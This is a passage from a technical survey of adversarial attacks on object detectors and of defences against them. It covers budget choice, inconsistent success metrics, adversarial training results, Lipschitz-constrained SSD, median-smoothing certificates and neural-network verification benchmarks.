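The four attacks had similar effects despite their different goals. On the driving scenes of BDD100K, AP also fell steadily as the budget grew. Noise did not lower AP at budgets up to ε = 4 and lowered it only slightly at larger ones.

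The common budgets of 8/255 and 10/255 are on the flat part of the VOC curve. If two good attacks both reduce AP to almost zero there, the result cannot show which is stronger. Comparing them at 1 or 2 grey levels would show this. The lowest budget, 0.25 grey levels, is less practical because rounding to 8 bits would undo the attack.

This curve describes one attack method on one type of detector. EBAD responds very differently to a larger budget. When Winter and colleagues raised ε from 10 to 50, YOLOv3's mAP under attack fell only from 22.0 to 18.1, while LPIPS rose from 0.11 to 0.62, so the extra budget mostly made the perturbation easier to see.

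### Success rates that cannot be compared

A success rate needs a rule for what counts as a success and a set of cases to count. Papers differ on both:

- EBAD counts the images in which the chosen object has the chosen class and a box with an IoU above 0.3.
- The contour attack by Zhang and colleagues counts a detection as surviving if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence exceeds a threshold that depends on the detector.
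- DPAttack, a patch attack that Nguyen and colleagues describe, counts an image only if the detector reports no boxes at all.
- Chow and colleagues count objects for vanishing and mislabelling, but images for fabrication.

These rules can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose ten images contain four objects each. Attack A hides three of the four objects in every image, while Attack B hides all four in five images and none in the other five.

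| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects hidden | 75% | 50% |
| Images with at least one object hidden | 100% | 50% |
| Images with every object hidden | 0% | 50% |
| Average number of objects still found per image | 1 | 2 |

Attack A does better than Attack B on three of the measures but fails completely on the fourth. An attacker who wants to hide a crowd from a counting system might prefer A, while one who needs the scene to appear empty would prefer B.

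The reported success rate also depends on the IoU threshold. If a mislabelled box has an IoU of 0.43 with the object, the attack succeeds under EBAD's rule but would fail with a threshold of 0.5.

For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues compared attacks by the percentage fall in mAP rather than by success rate. This makes the numbers comparable, but it still favours untargeted attacks over attacks that change only one object. Winter and colleagues' AP_loc and CSR only partly solve this problem, because neither measures whether a mislabelled object received the class the attacker chose.

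### What a paper needs to report

To let readers interpret and reproduce a result, a paper should give:

- the norm, the range of pixel values, and whether ε limits each step or the finished image, along with the distances measured on the image the detector receives
- the image size during the attack, and any resizing or rounding between the attack and the detector
- the adversarial loss, the starting point, the step size, the number of steps and restarts, and the number of calls to the target and to any surrogates
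- the detector's implementation and weights, its clean score, and the IoU threshold or thresholds behind each mAP figure
- the exact rule for success, including the confidence threshold and whether the rate counts images, true objects or originally detected objects
- results at several budgets, with random noise of the same size as a control
- the spread of any perceptual score across images, and a test with human viewers if the paper claims that people cannot see the perturbation

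## The same constrained problem in defence and certification

Developers who want a robust detector face the attacker's problem too. In adversarial training, they solve it to produce training images. In certification, they try to prove that no perturbation within the budget is damaging.

### A minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations

Adversarial training looks for the weights W that solve

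minimise over W: the average over training images of [ max L(x + δ, y; W) subject to: ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

Here L is the detector's training loss and y is the list of true objects. The inner problem is an untargeted attack, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the attacked images.

The norm in the inner problem affects which weights come out best. Suppose two linear detectors both give a dog a clean score of 1.4. Detector A has the gradient (3, −4) from the earlier two-pixel example, and detector B has the gradient (5, 0). The dual-norm rule gives the lowest score an attacker can reach with a budget of 0.2:

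| Limit on δ | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| L2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| L1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Training against L∞ attacks favours B, training against L1 attacks favours A, and training against L2 attacks favours neither. Similarly, the loss determines which errors the developer trains against, although the benefit can extend to other errors. For example, Zhang and Wang's localisation-only training also helped against classification attacks.

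For a real network, the developer can only approximate the inner maximum. PGD finds a perturbation whose loss is at or below the true maximum, so training minimises an underestimate of the worst case. If the search is weak, training may produce weights that make the search fail without making the detector robust.

### Training on one attack or several

Winter and colleagues tested which attacks make the best training data. They fine-tuned COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN models on attacked images from the VOC 2007 training and validation sets. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP on the test set at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The numbers after CAA and EBAD are their values of ε, which is defined differently for each attack.

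| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 10 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.8 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD 10 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
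| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on OSFD protected YOLOv3 fairly well against CAA and EBAD, but training on CAA or EBAD left it more vulnerable to OSFD. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised mAP under the strongest EBAD attack by 11.3 points and lowered it on clean images by only 0.5 points. Each original photograph appears only once in a mixed training set, so the gain does not come from extra data. The same mixture gave Faster R-CNN a similar gain, from 51.5 to 62.1.

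Winter and colleagues also mixed attacked images with clean ones, and concluded that training on attacked images alone is better. Reducing the share of CAA images from 100% to 25% raised clean mAP by 2 points but lowered mAP under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0. The evidence for their conclusion is weaker when training on OSFD images, where the same reduction lowered mAP under OSFD by only 5 points.

These results probably overstate how robust the detectors became. The model trained on EBAD 50 scored 70.0 on EBAD 10 images and 68.7 on clean ones. An attack computed on that model's own gradients should not improve its accuracy, so the test images were probably generated using the original weights. If so, the table measures protection against transferred perturbations, and a new white-box attack on each trained model could lower accuracy much more.

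This would also help explain why fine-tuning on clean images more than doubled mAP under EBAD 10. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to a closer match between the training and test data. But clean mAP did not change, and moving the weights away from those the attacker used can by itself weaken a perturbation.

### Starting from a robust backbone

Most detectors start with a backbone pretrained to classify images. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) used backbones adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, a large classification dataset. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, setting the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of its usual value.

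FreeAT shortens adversarial training by using each batch of images four times in a row and carrying the perturbation over from one pass to the next. Detectors trained this way were about as robust as those trained with a full PGD search, which took 20 times as long.

The next table gives the mAP of Faster R-CNN on VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The attacks use 20 steps of PGD and an L∞ budget of 8 grey levels. The combined attack raises both loss terms and weights them to account for how common each class is.

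| Backbone and training loss | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone, no adversarial training | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary backbone, summed loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary backbone, Zhang and Wang's method | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Robust backbone, summed loss | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| Robust backbone, Zhang and Wang's method | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |

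The choice of inner loss changed the scores by at most 1.5 points. The new backbone and training recipe raised mAP by more than 11 points under every attack and by at least about 10 on clean images.

The slower learning rate matters because fine-tuning can destroy the backbone's robustness. At the full rate with the same optimiser, mAP under the classification attack was 21.2, close to the 20.0 of a detector with an ordinary backbone. Freezing the backbone gave an mAP of 30.0.

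Li, Chen and Hu compared three types of detector on COCO with a budget of 4 grey levels. Each cell gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first on clean images and then under the classification attack. DN-DETR is a relative of DETR that needs less training, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer backbone about the same size as ResNet-50.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial training, robust ConvNeXt-T |
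|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

With the same robust backbone, the three detectors scored within 2.5 points of one another under attack, although they produce boxes in very different ways. Li, Chen and Hu then added layers to the ConvNeXt-T backbone and made the rest of each detector smaller. This raised the best score under the classification attack to 33.3, with no loss of speed. The attack still removed about 40% of clean mAP, at half the perturbation budget of the VOC tests.

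### Limiting how fast the output can change

Adversarial training depends on the attacks the developer chooses. Lébé and colleagues instead limit how strongly the network can respond to any small change. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L in the L2 norm if, for every image x and perturbation δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

Suppose L is 1 and a candidate box's raw score for "dog" is 2 points above its score for "background". The gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 times the L2 norm of δ, so no perturbation with an L2 norm below 1.41 can raise "background" above "dog". This is still a small budget, since an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a 300 × 300 colour image allows an L2 norm of up to 16.3.

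The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers, so the usual approach is to keep each layer's constant at 1. In LipSSD, Lébé and colleagues do this for nearly all of SSD's backbone and for its classification layers. They constrain the convolution weights to be close to orthogonal, so that a layer neither amplifies a change nor shrinks it much. They also replace the ReLU activation with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. They leave the layers that predict box coordinates unconstrained. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the convolutions, which improves clean accuracy but allows a larger Lipschitz constant.

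A setting called the temperature, τ, controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The classification loss becomes

(1/τ) · CE(τ · scores, true class)

where CE is cross-entropy. With two classes and a gap of 2 between their scores, the gradient that widens the gap is 0.12 at τ = 1 but only 0.00005 at τ = 5. A low temperature therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, which makes them harder to reverse, while a high one lets training concentrate on examples the detector still gets wrong.

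Lébé and colleagues tested the models with DAG, three TOG attacks, and PGD on each loss term. The next table gives mAP on VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The attacks on the first three models use an L2 budget of 3. The last two columns compare models after Zhang and Wang's adversarial training, with a budget of 5.

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD | SSD, adversarially trained | SLipSSD, adversarially trained |
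|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Localisation | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

LipSSD resisted every attack far better than ordinary SSD without training on attacked images, but it lost 22 points of clean mAP. Lébé and colleagues report that combining SLipSSD with adversarial training improves results by up to 15 points on attacks not used in training. Only the mislabelling attack showed a gain that large. The gains on the other three unseen attacks were between 1.6 and 5.2 points, and the combination did slightly worse on the two attacks used in training.

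The method reduced clean accuracy much less on simpler data. On KITTI, with a budget of 1, LipSSD scored 76.8 on clean images and 65.3 under the classification attack, compared with 79.8 and 22.9 for SSD. On LARD, a dataset of airport runways seen from approaching aircraft, LipSSD kept a clean mAP of 94.8 but fell to 22.4 under the same attack. A Lipschitz version of FCOS scored 67.1 under that attack on LARD but lost nearly 8 points of clean mAP.

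Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training SSD, but the trained detector runs at normal speed. The orthogonality constraints also prevent training from starting with standard pre-trained weights, so a developer cannot simply use Li, Chen and Hu's backbones in LipSSD. Lébé and colleagues suggest that backbones pre-trained with the same constraints could recover some of the lost accuracy.

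### What a search can prove

All the attacked scores above come from searches. A successful search proves that the detector can fail within the budget, but a failed search doesn't prove that it can't. A search gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss in the inner problem, while a certificate gives an upper bound.

A failed search can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with RobustDet, a defence for SSD. Its developers reported an mAP of 41.5 under a classification attack on VOC. Li, Chen and Hu ran the attack on the released model with the same budget of 8 grey levels and changed only the PGD step size, from 8 grey levels to 2. The mAP fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. RobustDet relies on a component that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. Li, Chen and Hu found that this component worked only on large perturbations, so an attack that took several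 small steps got past it.

The same difference appears in the scoring rules of an annual competition for verification tools, which are programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains the scoring. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time or cannot decide, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

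A counterexample needs checking because computers round numbers. Since 2026, the perturbed input has had to lie exactly within the budget. If the network's output misses the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to overrule another tool's proof.

### Median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, introduced the first certified defence for object detectors. It works with any detector and requires no retraining:

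1. The defender makes 2,000 copies of the image and adds different Gaussian noise to each. The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels.
2. A separate network removes most of the noise, and the detector runs on every copy, including its NMS step.
3. The defender lines up the boxes from the different copies and takes the median of each coordinate.

The guarantee covers this smoothed detector, not the original one. It says that if the L2 norm of δ is below ε, the median on the attacked image lies between two percentiles of the noisy results on the clean image:

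lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ) and upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Chiang and colleagues use ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44 and the percentiles are the 7.5th and 92.5th. If the left edge of a box is at 90 pixels at the lower percentile and 110 pixels at the upper one, no allowed perturbation can move the median outside that range. The defender estimates the percentiles from samples, so each bound holds with 99.999% confidence rather than with certainty.

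The median works much better here than the mean. For a coordinate that can range from 0 to 640 and has a mean of 320, the corresponding guarantee is only that the mean stays between about 48 and 592, however closely the noisy results agree. The bounds on the median tighten as the results agree more.

To certify a predicted box, Chiang and colleagues form all 16 combinations of the highest and lowest values of its four coordinates and take the lowest IoU with the true box. Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and each edge of the prediction can be up to 10 pixels off. The worst case is an 80 × 80 box with an IoU of 0.64, which passes a threshold of 0.5. If each edge can be 15 pixels off, the worst IoU is 0.49 and the certificate fails.

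The table gives AP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Original, clean | Smoothed, clean | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66 | 31.93 | 4.21 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28 | 30.53 | 1.67 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47 | 29.89 | 1.54 |

These certified scores are very low, even though the budget is tiny. An L2 norm of 0.36 spread evenly over a 416 × 416 colour image changes each value by only 0.13 grey levels.

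One reason is the noise, which lowers accuracy before any attack. Without the denoising network, YOLOv3's certified AP was only 0.44.

Another problem is that the detector outputs an unordered list. If a dog on the left disappears in some copies, a dog on the right can take its place in the list, and the coordinates of that entry jump from one dog to the other. Chiang and colleagues reduce this by sorting boxes by position and grouping them by class and by region of the image. Without the groups, certified AP was 1.24. Missing boxes get a coordinate of infinity, so the detector must find an object in at least 92.5% of the copies for the certificate to rule out its disappearance.

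The certificate must also allow for false boxes. Certified precision is the number of boxes certain to be correct divided by the largest number of boxes that any allowed perturbation could produce. In a test on 500 images, raising ε from 0.10 to 0.50 cut certified recall by about half, from 13.5% to 6.8%, but cut certified precision by about three quarters, from 63.1% to 15.8%.

The smoothed detector's true robustness may be much higher than these figures. The bound treats the four coordinates separately, so it allows for worst-case boxes that perhaps no single perturbation can produce. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed YOLOv3 with DAG, recall fell by only 1.1%, and they conclude that the bound is probably loose. But the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy samples, so a stronger search might do more damage.

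### Later certificates and the problem of NMS

More recent work mostly uses formal verification, which computes bounds on the network's output instead of sampling it. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) uses interval bound propagation. The method starts with the range of values each pixel can take, computes the range of every value in the next layer, and continues through the network until it gives a range for each box coordinate.

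They then compute the lowest possible IoU exactly. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a weaker bound because it treats the overlap and the area of the predicted box as if they could vary separately. For the 100 × 100 box with edges up to 10 pixels off, it combines the overlap of the smallest box with the area of the largest, giving a bound of 0.36. The exact minimum is 0.64, so the exact calculation certifies a box that interval arithmetic would not.

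Cohen and colleagues tested small networks that output a single box around a handwritten digit or a runway, so the networks did not need NMS. Their L∞ budgets went up to 0.002, about half a grey level. According to Lébé and colleagues, Nirala and Sarkar (2025) used interval bounds to train and certify a modified YOLOv2 for runway detection on 128 × 128 pixel crops.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a YOLOv2 benchmark with a much smaller backbone than the original. Its images are 52 × 52 pixels, with 1/64 as many pixels as a 416 × 416 image, and the network outputs 845 candidate boxes. A tool must prove that no vanishing attack can succeed, meaning that for every allowed perturbation, at least one box still finds the object with a confidence above a set threshold.

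But the benchmark checks the raw candidates before NMS. A correct box could pass this test and still be missing from the final output if a badly placed box of the same class with a higher score suppressed it, as in ShiftAttack. The property also does not limit false boxes, so it does not rule out an attack like Daedalus.

Including NMS makes the proof much harder because whether one box survives depends on the others. Suppose box A's score can range from 0.70 to 0.95, box B's from 0.60 to 0.85, and their IoU from 0.40 to 0.60. With an NMS threshold of 0.45, the bounds allow the detector to keep only A, only B, or both. Ten separate pairs like this allow 3^10, or 59,049, different outputs. To certify AP, the verifier must also account for how the boxes in each possible output match the true objects, since a change in one box can turn another from a false positive into a true positive.

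Median smoothing avoids this analysis by treating NMS as part of the function it samples, but it needs 2,000 detector runs per image. Lébé and colleagues see Lipschitz networks as a promising route to certified detectors, but LipSSD does not provide a certificate because its box coordinates have no Lipschitz bound and it uses ordinary SSD's thresholding and NMS.
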